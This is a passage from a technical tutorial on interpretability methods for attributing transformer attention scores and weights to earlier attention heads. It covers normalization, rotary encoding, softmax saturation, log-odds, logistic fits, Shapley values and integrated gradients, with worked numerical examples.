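Freezing the scale leaves out each component's effect on the scale itself. Suppose a component writes to the source token only in directions the later head does not use, so its contribution to the score is zero. If the scale at that token is 10 but would have been 8 without the component, removing the component would make the key 25% longer and, biases aside, raise a score of 4 to 5. The effect is milder at the destination token, because a change of scale there multiplies all the scores in the row by the same factor, which makes the attention sharper or flatter without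 changing the order of the source tokens.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) gives some idea of how much error an approximation to this step can introduce. Layer normalization mixes information about a token's position with information about its content, and the paper replaces the true keys of six first-layer heads with approximate keys that keep the two separate. This typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to different tokens. The error is small, but first-layer heads receive no input from earlier heads, so we can't infer from this how accurate an approximation would be deeper in the model.

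#### Biases

Each bias gets its own row or column. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the resulting terms for a model whose activations have been broken into features: query feature with key feature, query feature with key bias, query bias with key feature, and query bias with key bias. The two terms with the key bias cancel in the softmax, like head C's contribution, unless the model uses rotary encoding.

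The query bias multiplied by the rest of the key does not cancel, because keys differ between source tokens. This term makes a head favor some source tokens regardless of the destination token, and it is part of the explanation that Ran-Milo and colleagues give for attention sinks in GPT-2. A query-side split should list the term separately, because the earlier heads didn't write the query bias. A key-side split should include it in the earlier components' totals, because they wrote the keys that the bias multiplies.

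#### Rotary position encoding

The rotations in rotary encoding are linear, so we can rotate each piece separately and the split remains exact. But there is no longer a single QK matrix, because the matrix that connects two residual vectors now depends on how far apart the tokens are.

Franco and colleagues get it back by moving the biases and rotations into the residual vectors. Write $W^{\dagger}$ for the pseudoinverse of $W$. If the columns of $W_Q$ are linearly independent, $W_Q^{\dagger} W_Q$ is the identity matrix, and likewise for $W_K$. Let $b_Q$ and $b_K$ be the query and key biases, and $\mathcal{R}_d$ and $\mathcal{R}_s$ the rotations at the two positions. Define

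$$c_d^{\top} = b_Q^{\top} W_Q^{\dagger}, \qquad M_d = W_Q\, \mathcal{R}_d\, W_Q^{\dagger},$$

$$c_s = (W_K^{\dagger})^{\top} b_K, \qquad M_s = (W_K^{\top})^{\dagger}\, \mathcal{R}_s^{\top}\, W_K^{\top}.$$

On the query side, $W_Q^{\dagger}$ meets $W_Q$ and drops out:

$$(x_d + c_d)^{\top} M_d\, W_Q = (x_d + c_d)^{\top}\, W_Q\, \mathcal{R}_d = \left(x_d^{\top} W_Q + b_Q^{\top}\right) \mathcal{R}_d.$$

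This is the rotated query, bias included. The key side works in the same way, so

$$(x_d + c_d)^{\top} M_d\; W_Q W_K^{\top}\; M_s\,(x_s + c_s)$$

equals the model's score before the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, with the same QK matrix for every pair of positions. To split it, multiply each component's normalized output by $M_d$ or $M_s$ and carry on as before, with $c_d$ and $c_s$ as the bias pieces.

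The construction requires matrices that don't greatly amplify rounding errors. Franco and colleagues checked the condition number, which measures this risk, for every head in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, and found values below 1,000 and usually much lower. Someone who only wants to split a score can rotate the pieces instead of using the construction. The construction is more useful for methods that break the QK matrix into singular directions.

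#### Normalized queries and keys

Some models normalize a second time, after computing the queries and keys. It's worth checking a model's technical report or configuration file for this before splitting its scores. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives a common form, which divides each query by the root mean square of its own entries:

$$\hat q = \frac{\gamma_q \odot q}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_{\text{head}}} \sum_m q_m^2 + \epsilon}},$$

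where $\gamma_q$ is a set of learned weights and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Keys get the same treatment. The remedy is to save this second scale and freeze it too.

According to *SwiftQK* (2026), recent series of open models instead compute one scale from the queries of all the heads in a layer. An earlier head can then change a later head's scores by changing only the queries of the neighboring heads, since those queries affect the shared scale. A split with frozen scales will miss this effect.

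Freezing the scale can miss a large effect here. *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization* (2026) proves that, ignoring $\epsilon$, lengthening or shortening a token's vector doesn't change a normalized score. Suppose E contributes (1, 0) to a query and H contributes (2, 0), and each head has its own scale. The split assigns two-thirds of the score to H. But if we remove H, the remaining query of (1, 0) normalizes to the same vector as (3, 0) did, so the score doesn't change. Ordinary layer normalization can produce the same result, but only if H's output lines up with the rest of the whole residual vector. With normalized queries, the two only need to line up in the few dimensions that the later head uses.

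#### Capped scores

A model can also cap its scores, for example by replacing each score $z$ with $c \tanh(z/c)$, which keeps it between $-c$ and $c$. The split then applies to the score before the cap. When $|z|$ is much smaller than $c$, the cap barely changes the score and we can ignore it.

For larger scores, the cap shrinks differences, and a shift shared by all the source tokens no longer cancels. With a cap of 50, scores of 20 and 0 become 19.0 and 0. Adding 20 to both scores gives 40 and 20, which become 33.2 and 19.0, so the gap falls from 19.0 to 14.2. A component that looks irrelevant because it raises every score equally would therefore make the attention less sharp. When a model's scores come near the cap, the cap needs to be treated as a nonlinear step, like the softmax.

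### Direct contributions and those that pass through other components

Everything so far concerns direct contributions, meaning a component's own output as it stands in the residual stream just before the later head. An earlier head can also change what the components in between write, which corresponds to Wendler's $R(a)$.

In the breakdown of head 10.7, MLP 0 gets most of the key-side credit, but its information about the word's identity comes from the embedding. On the query side, the credit goes to heads 9.6 and 9.9, although the S-inhibition heads strongly influence which name those two copy. A direct split correctly includes these name movers, because the later head's query contains their output. However, we can't use it to predict the effect of removing an S-inhibition head.

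The two kinds of effect can have opposite signs. Suppose H adds 2 to a score through the query, and a head between H and the later head copies H's output with the sign reversed, adding −1.5. The split correctly assigns 2 to H and −1.5 to the intermediate head. If we remove H before the intermediate head runs, both contributions disappear, so the score falls by only 0.5.

Something like this happens in real models. *an adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, a post from a 2023 training program for alignment researchers, presents evidence that later heads in a small four-layer model consistently erase what an earlier head wrote. The direct effects of the earlier head and the heads that erase its output are negatively correlated, so direct logit attribution makes the earlier head look more important than it is. The post is about logits, but attention scores are computed from the same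 residual stream, so we should suspect the same problem when contributions to a score are large and opposite in sign.

We can trace some indirect contributions with the same arithmetic. If we hold an intermediate head's attention weights fixed and again freeze the scales, its output splits exactly into one part for each component that had written at the tokens it attended to. One row of the table, say for S-inhibition head 8.6, then becomes several rows, such as "duplicate-token head, by way of 8.6". These rows replace the original one, since listing both would count the same contribution twice.

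In models without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues trace such paths back to the tokens. MLP layers prevent this in ordinary transformers, because their output is a nonlinear function of their input and can't be split exactly among the parts of that input. Holding the intermediate head's attention fixed also leaves out any influence on where that head attends. The S-inhibition heads influence where the name movers attend, and through them affect head 10.7. This influence passes through another softmax.

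## Why the softmax makes contributions nonlinear, and what a logistic model can recover

Attention scores can be divided exactly among the earlier heads, but attention weights can't. In the constructed example, head A adds 3 to the target's score whatever the other heads do. Those 3 units raise the target's weight by 0.576 if A acts alone and by 0.478 if B has already acted.

### What a small contribution does

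For a fixed destination token, $A_j$ is the attention weight on source token $j$, and $A_s$ is the weight on the target. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the softmax derivatives. Raising the target's score increases $A_s$ at the rate $A_s(1-A_s)$, and raising the score of another source token $j$ decreases $A_s$ at the rate $A_s A_j$.

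An earlier head usually changes several scores at once. Suppose it contributes $c_j$ to the score of each source token $j$, and we turn all of these contributions up by a small fraction $\varepsilon$. The target's weight changes by

$$\Delta A_s \approx \varepsilon\Big[A_s(1-A_s)\,c_s - \sum_{j\neq s} A_s A_j\, c_j\Big] = \varepsilon\, A_s\Big(c_s - \sum_{j} A_j\, c_j\Big).$$

The last sum is the head's mean contribution over all source tokens, weighted by the attention each token already receives. A head raises the target's weight only if its contribution to the target's score exceeds this mean. If it adds the same amount to every score, as C does, the bracket is zero. If it only lowers a rival's score, as B does, the mean is negative and the target's weight rises, though not by much when the rival already receives little attention.

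We can rearrange the formula to compare it with relative attention:

$$\Delta A_s \approx \varepsilon\, A_s(1-A_s)\Big(c_s - \sum_{j\neq s}\frac{A_j}{1-A_s}\,c_j\Big).$$

The bracket is the head's contribution to relative attention, except that the mean over the other tokens now counts each of them by its share of the remaining attention. The factor in front, $A_s(1-A_s)$, is largest when the weight is 0.5 and shrinks toward zero at both ends. Adding 1 to the target's score has very different effects depending on the weight it starts from:

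| Weight before | $A_s(1-A_s)$ | Weight after adding 1 to the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.027 |
| 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.731 |
| 0.947 | 0.051 | 0.980 |
| 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.996 |

A pattern near the top of this range is saturated, meaning further contributions hardly change it. Because every $A_j$ in the formula depends on what all the heads have written, one head's effect depends on which others are present.

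#### Why the derivative misjudges whole heads

The derivative is accurate for small changes, but removing a head is often a large change. In the constructed example, the derivative at the full pattern gives A a credit of 0.152 and B a credit of 0.012. Removing A alone lowers the weight by 0.478, and removing B alone lowers it by 0.037, both about three times the credit. If we instead take the derivative where no head has acted and every weight is 1/3, the credits are 0.667 and 0.222, both too large.

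Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *AtP*. They wanted a fast estimate of how much a model's output would change if they replaced one query or key with the one from another prompt. In Pythia-12B, a gradient estimate ranked many important queries and keys far too low, and replacing many of these had a large effect on attention. They corrected many of the errors by recomputing the softmax with the new query or key and using gradients only for the rest of the model. For all the queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

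To explain an attention weight, we don't need the gradient at all. If we know the pattern and a head's contributions, the target's weight without that head is

$$A_s^{\text{without}} = \frac{A_s\, e^{-c_s}}{\sum_j A_j\, e^{-c_j}}.$$

For head A, the numerator is 0.947 × 0.050 = 0.047 and the denominator is 0.101, which gives 0.468. This is exact for direct contributions with frozen scales, and it doesn't require running the model again.

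When one component feeds both the query and the key, the gradient also counts the same match twice, once on each side, as happens when we add query-side and key-side shares. Edin and colleagues divide by 2 to correct for this, but they admit that the correction is too coarse for a component that contributes mainly to one side. Working on one side at a time avoids the double counting.

### Credit depends on the order

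Since C never changes the weight, only A and B matter in the constructed example. We can build the pattern up from nothing in two orders:

| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.576 | 0.037 | 0.613 |
| B, then A | 0.478 | 0.135 | 0.613 |

Each row sums to the total change of 0.613, because its steps lead from 1/3 to 0.947, but the softmax gives no reason to prefer one row to the other. Measuring each head separately gives effects that don't sum to the total. Adding each head alone gives 0.576 and 0.135, which sum to 0.711, and removing each from the full set gives 0.478 and 0.037, which sum to 0.515. To get a single set of credits that sums to 0.613, we need a further rule, such as averaging over the orders or following a path from no heads to both heads.

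#### Redundant heads, and heads that need each other

The discrepancy can be much larger. For example, three source tokens start with scores of zero, and two earlier heads, M and N, each add 4 to the score of one of them, the target. The target's weight is 0.333 with neither head, 0.965 with one, and 0.999 with both. Together the heads raise the weight by 0.666, but removing either one lowers it by only 0.035, so removing one head at a time would make each seem to matter little.

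Edin and colleagues use an analogy from Judea Pearl for cases like this. Two soldiers in a firing squad shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have been fatal. The prisoner still dies if only one soldier is stopped, so if we test the soldiers by stopping them one at a time, we would conclude that neither was responsible.

The opposite can happen when the target has to overcome a strong rival. Suppose there are only two source tokens, the target and a rival that scores 8. The target's score starts at 0, and two heads each add 6 to it. The target's weight is 0.0003 with neither head, 0.119 with one and 0.982 with both. Removing either head from the pair lowers the weight by 0.863, so the two drops sum to 1.726, more than the total change of 0.982. In both examples the heads' contributions to the score add. Whether two heads look redundant or indispensable depends on where the target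 falls on the softmax curve, given the other scores.

Source tokens can be redundant too. Edin and colleagues describe a head that divides its attention equally between two tokens with identical values. If we suppress the score of one, the softmax moves its weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. They call this attention self-repair. They selected cases where the important tokens made similar contributions to the output. In these cases, suppressing the two largest scores together consistently had more effect than the sum of the effects of suppressing each alone. They found such cases in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. This suggests that self-repair is common, but its exact frequency is uncertain because the count depends on thresholds they chose to get a manageable set of instances.

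This kind of redundancy affects the output more than it affects the attention weight. An earlier head that moves a later head's attention from one mention of a name to another can get a lot of credit for the attention pattern without changing the model's prediction.

### Log-odds turn the weight back into a sum

With two source tokens, a target $s$ and a rival $r$, dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_s}$ gives

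$$A_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z_s}+e^{z_r}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_s-z_r)}}.$$

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Its inverse is the log-odds, so $\ln\frac{A_s}{1-A_s} = z_s - z_r$. Measuring attention in log-odds removes the saturation and the order dependence. In the last example, each of the two heads adds 6 to the log-odds in either order, and together they raise it from −8 to 4.

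With more source tokens, there are two ways to extend this. The pairwise log-odds, $\ln(A_s/A_r)$, are the familiar score difference between the target and one rival, so contributions to them still add exactly. The one-against-the-rest log-odds compare the target with all the others together:

$$\ln\frac{A_s}{1-A_s} = z_s - \ln\sum_{j\neq s} e^{z_j}.$$

The second term is called the log-sum-exp of the other scores. In the constructed example it is $\ln(e^{-1}+e^{1}) = 1.13$, so the target's log-odds are 4 − 1.13 = 2.87. The logistic function converts these log-odds back into the attention weight of 0.947.

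The log-sum-exp stays close to the highest of the other tokens' scores unless many scores are near that maximum, so it summarizes the competing scores better than the plain mean used in relative attention. In the earlier example with 100 source tokens, relative attention gave almost all the credit to the contribution that hardly changed the weight. In log-odds, lowering the score of the one high-scoring competing token adds 1.97, while lowering the scores of the 98 irrelevant tokens adds only 0.004.

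However, contributions to the one-against-the-rest log-odds don't always add. They do in the constructed example, where A contributes 3 and B contributes 0.57 in either order. But suppose a fourth head D lowers the third token's score by 2, just as B lowers the rival's. Starting from equal scores, whichever of B and D acts first adds 0.57, and the other then adds 1.43. The first reduction adds less because the other competing token still has its full score.

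Additivity fails only because of changes to the competing scores. If we change only the target's key, the log-sum-exp of the competing scores is constant, and the log-odds change by exactly as much as the target's score. Kramár and colleagues also observe that the softmax becomes a logistic function when only one key varies. So the key-side contributions that earlier heads wrote at the target token add exactly in one-against-the-rest log-odds, as long as the other keys stay fixed. Query-side contributions generally don't, because they change all the scores in the row.

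*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyzes another exact case, a head that copies from one position and treats all the others alike. If the target position's score is $g$ higher than each of the other $L-1$ scores, its log-odds are $g - \ln(L-1)$. With $g = 5$, the target's weight is 0.94 among 10 tokens but only 0.13 among 1,000. The same contributions from earlier heads can therefore produce a sharp pattern in a short prompt and a diffuse one in a long prompt.

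#### Sums of scores are products of factors

Because the softmax exponentiates each score, contributions that add in the score multiply before normalization:

$$A_s \propto e^{z_s} = \prod_i e^{c_s^{(i)}}.$$

Head A multiplies the target's unnormalized weight by $e^3 \approx 20$, and head B multiplies the rival's by $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. Head C multiplies every token's weight by $e \approx 2.7$, a factor that cancels when we divide by the total.

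The first layer of GPT-2 small is a simple case because its heads receive only a token embedding and a position embedding. With the approximate keys described earlier, which keep position and content separate, a source token's unnormalized weight is the product of a position factor and a content factor. The position factors alone give the pattern the head would have if all the tokens were identical, and the content factors reweight that pattern.

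Bayes' rule has the same form as the softmax, since it multiplies a prior by a likelihood and divides by the total. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) shows that attention weights are Bayesian posterior probabilities when each score equals the log prior of a source token plus the log likelihood of the query given that token, up to a shared constant. We can't tell from the algebra whether a trained head's scores represent these quantities.

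### Fitting a logistic model across prompts

On a single prompt, every contribution enters the pairwise log-odds with a coefficient of exactly 1, so there is nothing to estimate. A fitted logistic model is a statistical summary of many prompts. It uses the contributions of a few earlier heads to predict how strongly a later head attends to a target.

With two source tokens, or a target and one chosen rival, the model is

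$$p_n = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i\, x_{ni}\big)},$$

where $x_{ni}$ is what earlier head $i$ added to the score difference on prompt $n$, and the coefficients $\beta$ are fitted. With more source tokens, we can give each of them a predicted score $\sum_i \beta_i c_{nij}$, where $c_{nij}$ is the contribution of head $i$ to the score of token $j$, and put these through a softmax. Statisticians know this as the multinomial logit, a model of how people choose among alternatives that *Logic-Logit* (2026) traces to work by Luce in 1959 and Plackett in 1975. Here the source tokens are the alternatives.

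One way to fit it is as follows:

1. Choose the later head and a rule that picks the destination and the target in every prompt, such as the final token and the indirect object. Include prompts on which the head attends elsewhere, or there will be little to predict.
2. Split the scores on each prompt and save the contributions of the chosen earlier heads.
3. Find the coefficients that minimize the cross-entropy between predicted and actual attention weights, $-\sum_n\sum_j A_{nj}\ln p_{nj}$. If there is a chosen rival, first rescale the two weights to sum to 1. We could instead predict only whether the weight exceeds some threshold, but that discards information and makes the answer depend on the threshold.
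4. Add a penalty on large coefficients and test the model on prompts left out of the fit. It's better to leave out whole templates, because two IOI prompts that differ only in their names are nearly copies.

If the predictors include every component and every bias term, coefficients of 1 reproduce the attention weights exactly. This is a good check on the code, but we learn nothing about the model from it. To learn about the model, we leave out most components and measure how well a few heads predict the pattern.

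#### Reading the coefficients

A coefficient of $\beta_i$ means that one more unit of contribution from head $i$ multiplies the predicted odds by $e^{\beta_i}$, with the other predictors held fixed. Its distance from 1 reflects the components we left out. If head $i$ has a coefficient of 1.8, the omitted components tend to add roughly 0.8 in the same direction for each unit that the head adds. A coefficient near zero suggests that they usually cancel the head's contribution, as when later heads erase what an earlier one wrote. It doesn't mean that the contribution has no direct effect. (Variation that the predictors don't explain also pulls logistic coefficients toward zero, so these readings are approximate.)

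The coefficients also don't measure contributions that are the same on every prompt. If a head always adds 3 to the score difference, the intercept $\beta_0$ absorbs that contribution, even though removing the head would lower the target's weight on every prompt. We should look at a head's average contribution as well as its coefficient before calling it unimportant.

#### Correlated heads and the choice of prompts

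Suppose two earlier heads make identical contributions on every prompt. Coefficients of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) then fit the data equally well. A penalty on squared coefficients selects (1, 1), while a penalty on absolute values is the same for all three. Heads are rarely identical in practice, but strongly correlated heads cause a milder version of this problem, in which the coefficients change a lot from one sample of prompts to the next.

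Such correlations are probably common. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reconstructs the queries, keys and values of individual heads from linear combinations of a few other heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon-3 10B and OLMo-2 7B, the reconstruction improved steadily as the researchers added more of these other heads. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what heads compute internally, not what they contribute to a later head's scores. The IOI task gives a more specific reason for concern, since the S-inhibition heads all respond to the same repeated name.

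The choice of prompts can create correlations or hide differences. Franco and colleagues grouped GPT-2 small's IOI circuits by similarity and got two clean clusters, one for each order of the names. The signals that reach head 9.9 in the two clusters have negative cosine similarity. One set of coefficients fitted to both kinds of prompt would average two mechanisms and might describe neither. In Pythia-160M, the clusters followed the surface wording instead, so the same grouping may not suit another model. *Logic-Logit* describes a standard remedy for mixed populations, the mixed logit, which lets the coefficients vary between individuals. Fitting each template separately is simpler and is usually the first thing to try.

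### The nearest published examples

No published study seems to have fitted a logistic model of a later head's attention with earlier heads' contributions as predictors. The component splits in *Copy Suppression* look similar, but that paper computes the contributions from weights and activations rather than estimating them.

The nearest case with attention as the outcome is *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026), which asks when a fixed pattern can replace a head's attention. One of its patterns is a softmax with two fitted terms for each pair of tokens,

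$$p_{ij} \propto \exp\big(\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ depends on the source token's position and $\rho$ on its distance from the destination. The first can capture an attention sink and the second a preference for nearby tokens. The fit minimizes cross-entropy, as in step 3. But the predictors are positions, and the target is a single fixed pattern for each head, so the model can't explain why attention differs between two prompts of the same length.

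Several other studies use heads or other components as predictors, but they explain the model's output rather than a later head's attention pattern. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablates a random 75% of a model's heads, records an output logit, and repeats this 10,000 times for each sample. It then fits a linear regression that predicts the logit from which heads were intact, and tests it on held-out ablations. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) does much the same for components of many kinds of model, and interprets each coefficient as a component's additive contribution to the output on one example.

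Both fit a new regression for every example. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns a single attention-based function that estimates importance scores across examples, so a new example needs no ablations. However, it attributes the output to sources in the input, not to earlier heads.

Unlike observing many prompts, random ablation makes the predictors independent even if the heads normally act together, because the experimenter decides which heads to remove. But removing three-quarters of the heads puts a model in a state it never reaches in ordinary use. Interactions such as the redundancy of M and N also depend on how many heads remain, so the coefficients describe a head's average effect in a heavily damaged model.

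We could adapt this design to attention by removing random sets of earlier heads and regressing the log-odds of the target's weight on which heads were present. If we removed only their direct contributions to the query, with the scales frozen, the regression on pairwise log-odds would return the contributions we already had from splitting the scores. Removing the heads from the whole model would give us new information, because the coefficients would then include each head's effects through the components in between.

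## Sharing out the attention weight: Shapley values and integrated gradients

An earlier head's effect on an attention weight depends on the order in which we add the heads. Two rules from research on explaining model predictions can each give every head a single credit. A head's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order. With integrated gradients, we gradually scale up all the heads' contributions together and add up each head's effect along the way. Under either rule, the credits sum to the total change in the weight.

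### Earlier heads as players in a game

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published his rule in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game. Such a game has a set of players and a value function, which assigns a number to every group of players, or coalition. Here the players are the earlier heads, and the value of a coalition $G$ is the target's attention weight when only the heads in $G$ contribute to the scores:

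$$v(G) = \frac{\exp\!\big(b_s + \sum_{i \in G} c_s^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j \le d} \exp\!\big(b_j + \sum_{i \in G} c_j^{(i)}\big)}.$$

In this formula, $c_j^{(i)}$ is head $i$'s contribution to the score of source token $j$, and $b_j$ is that token's score when all the players are absent. In the constructed example with heads A, B and C, every $b_j$ is zero.

If $N$ is the set of all $n$ players, head $i$'s Shapley value is

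$$\phi_i = \sum_{G \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|G|!\,(n-|G|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(G \cup \{i\}) - v(G)\big].$$

The bracket is the change when head $i$ joins the coalition $G$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $G$ come before head $i$.

In the example, only the order of A and B matters. A adds 0.576 when it comes before B and 0.478 when it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.527. B adds 0.135 when it comes before A and 0.037 when it comes after, which averages to 0.086. C gets 0, and the three credits sum to 0.613, the full rise from 0.333 to 0.947.

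Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, list four properties that only the Shapley value has in combination. For an attention weight they mean the following:

- Efficiency: the credits sum to the difference between the weight with all the heads and the weight with none.
- Symmetry: two heads that would change the weight of every coalition by the same amount get the same credit.
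- Null player: a head that never changes the weight, whichever others are present, gets nothing. C is such a head.
- Linearity: if we add two value functions, the credits add too. A head's credit for the combined weight on two mentions of a name is the sum of its credits for each mention.

Linearity also lets us trace where a gain in attention came from. The weights in a row always sum to 1, so a head's credits across all the source tokens sum to zero. B's credit is −0.154 for the rival, 0.086 for the target and 0.068 for the third token, so about 44% of the attention B moves away from the rival goes to the third token rather than the target.

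The linearity here is in the value function, not in the scores. Doubling a head's contribution to the scores doesn't double its credit.

### Equal shares can hide opposite mechanisms

We can apply the same rule to the query-key table, where an earlier head H wrote into the query, another head K wrote into the key, and their match produced most of the score of 4. If the embedding pieces E and F are always present, the score starts at 0.5. H adds 0.5 if it comes first and 3.5 if it comes after K. K adds nothing if it comes first and 3 if it comes after H. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 2.0 for H and 1.5 for K. H gets all of the 0.5 it produces with F, and the two heads split equally the 3 they produce together.

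Unlike the query-side and key-side totals, the Shapley values sum to the 3.5 that H and K jointly add to the score. But K's value of 1.5 doesn't show that K does nothing on its own. A reader who sees only the Shapley values could reasonably conclude that K raises the score by 1.5 whether or not H is there.

Attention weights have the same problem. When H and K had to match to distinguish the target from one rival, the target's weight was 0.953 with both and 0.5 otherwise, so each gets a credit of 0.226. M and N, the two redundant heads from the previous section, also get equal credits, 0.333 each, even though either of them alone is nearly enough to produce the effect, while H and K are both needed.

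An interaction measure separates these cases. For two heads it is the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

$$I = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing).$$

| Pair | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and K | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.953 | 0.226, 0.226 | 0.453 |
| M and N | 0.333 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.999 | 0.333, 0.333 | −0.597 |
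| A and B | 0.333 | 0.909 | 0.468 | 0.947 | 0.527, 0.086 | −0.098 |

A positive value means that the heads' combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative value means that their effects overlap. But the softmax can produce either sign by itself. Two heads that each add 6 to the target's score against a rival at 8 have an interaction of 0.744 in the attention weight, even though neither head's effect on the score depends on the other. It is therefore useful to compute the interaction in the score too. In the score, H and K have an interaction of 3, as shown in their cell in the table, and M and N have none.

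For larger groups, game theorists use Harsanyi dividends. A coalition's dividend is the part of its value that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for, and a Shapley value gives each member an equal part of every dividend. Head A's 0.527 is its separate effect of 0.576 plus half of the −0.098 it shares with B. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) stops at pairs when it scores attention heads for pruning:

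$$\phi_i \approx \Delta(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \ne i} \Delta(\{i,j\}),$$

where $\Delta$ is the dividend. This is exact only when groups of three or more heads have no dividends of their own. The paper's value function is also very different from ours. It measures the entropy of the positions to which heads in the same layer attend most, so its dividends describe statistical overlap between patterns, not the influence of earlier heads on a later one.

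MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post titled *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, define interactions relative to a distribution of inputs instead of an empty coalition. For a product $f(x,y)=xy$ at the point $(x_0,y_0)$, their interaction term works out as

$$(x_0-\mu_x)(y_0-\mu_y) - \operatorname{Cov}(x,y),$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the averages over the distribution. It is large when both factors are unusual at once, beyond what their normal correlation would lead us to expect. This fits query-key matches well, because each cell of the table is a product of this kind (strictly, a sum of such products over the head's dimensions).

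MacLeod and colleagues point out that leaving interactions out assumes they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute, ablating a set of heads together and comparing the resulting change with the sum of the changes from ablating each head alone. A difference means that some of the heads interact, but the check doesn't identify which ones. Interactions may also cancel out, so the check can miss them.

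Measuring every interaction soon takes a lot of compute. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 108 heads in earlier layers, which form 5,778 pairs and 204,156 triples. *ProxySPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for those. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was better at choosing which heads to keep than a linear method that ignores interactions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, were much more important in the deeper layers.

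However, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a linear method was enough to locate heads that a model needs for arithmetic. With 300 evaluations across 1,024 heads, the linear method did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations across 96 heads. This comparison is weak evidence against measuring interactions, because ProxySPEX's original experiments used 5,000 evaluations. Both papers also measure performance on a task, so their results don't show how common interactions are in a later head's attention pattern.

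### Integrated gradients on the scores

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, a method for attributing a network's prediction to its input features. The method adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline input to the actual one, to avoid the errors that come from using gradients where a function is saturated.

Franco and colleagues apply the method to attention weights. They multiply all the scores in a row by a strength $t$ that goes from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ every score is zero and attention is uniform, and at $t=1$ the head has its actual pattern. Write $p_j(t)$ for the attention weights at strength $t$. If we turn up component $i$ alone from there, the target's weight changes at the rate given by the previous section's formula for a small contribution. Integrating that rate over the path gives the component's credit:

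$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(c_s^{(i)} - \sum_{j \le d} p_j(t)\, c_j^{(i)}\Big)\,dt.$$

The credits sum to the total change because the components' rates add up to the rate at which $p_s$ changes with $t$. The integral of that rate is $p_s(1) - p_s(0) = A_{ds} - 1/d$.

Here is the path for the constructed example:

| Strength $t$ | Target's weight | Rate for A | Rate for B | Rate for C |
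|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.569 | 0.736 | 0.185 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.537 | 0.096 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.886 | 0.303 | 0.037 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.947 | 0.152 | 0.012 | 0 |

The last row contains the gradient credits from the previous section, which were far too small. Averaging over the whole path gives 0.504 for A, 0.110 for B and 0 for C. A rough average of just these five rows, using the trapezoidal rule, is close, at 0.497 for A and 0.109 for B. Franco and colleagues use the same rule with 64 steps.

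Rearranging the formula shows what integrated gradients do to the linear split:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \sum_j g_j\, c_j^{(i)}, \qquad g_s = \int_0^1 p_s(1-p_s)\,dt, \qquad g_j = -\int_0^1 p_s\,p_j\,dt \quad (j \ne s).$$

The weights $g$ are the same for every component. In the example, they are 0.168 for the target, −0.055 for the rival and −0.113 for the third token. Unlike relative attention, this method counts each other token according to how much attention it and the target receive along the path. For one row of attention, we need to compute these weights only once, and each component's credit is then a single dot product.

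### Why the two methods give different credits

Both methods add up changes along paths from no heads to all heads. Shapley values use one path for each order in which the heads can be switched on one at a time, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the Shapley value as the average over these $n!$ paths for $n$ heads. Integrated gradients use a single straight path, along which all heads are scaled by the same fraction as it rises from 0 to 1.

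Economists know the straight-path version as the Aumann-Shapley value, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed for games with infinitely many tiny players. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) writes it as

$$\int_0^1 \big[v(tI + ds) - v(tI)\big]\,dt,$$

where $tI$ is a perfect sample containing a fraction $t$ of all the players, and $ds$ is one tiny player who joins it.

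If we cut the heads into smaller and smaller pieces, their Shapley values approach the integrated-gradients result. With whole heads, A gets 0.527 and B gets 0.086. If we cut each head into two equal halves, treat the four halves as players and add up each head's Shapley values, A gets 0.516 and B gets 0.097. With ever finer pieces, the credits approach the integrated-gradients values of 0.504 and 0.110. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) states the general version of this limit for functions that meet some basic regularity conditions.

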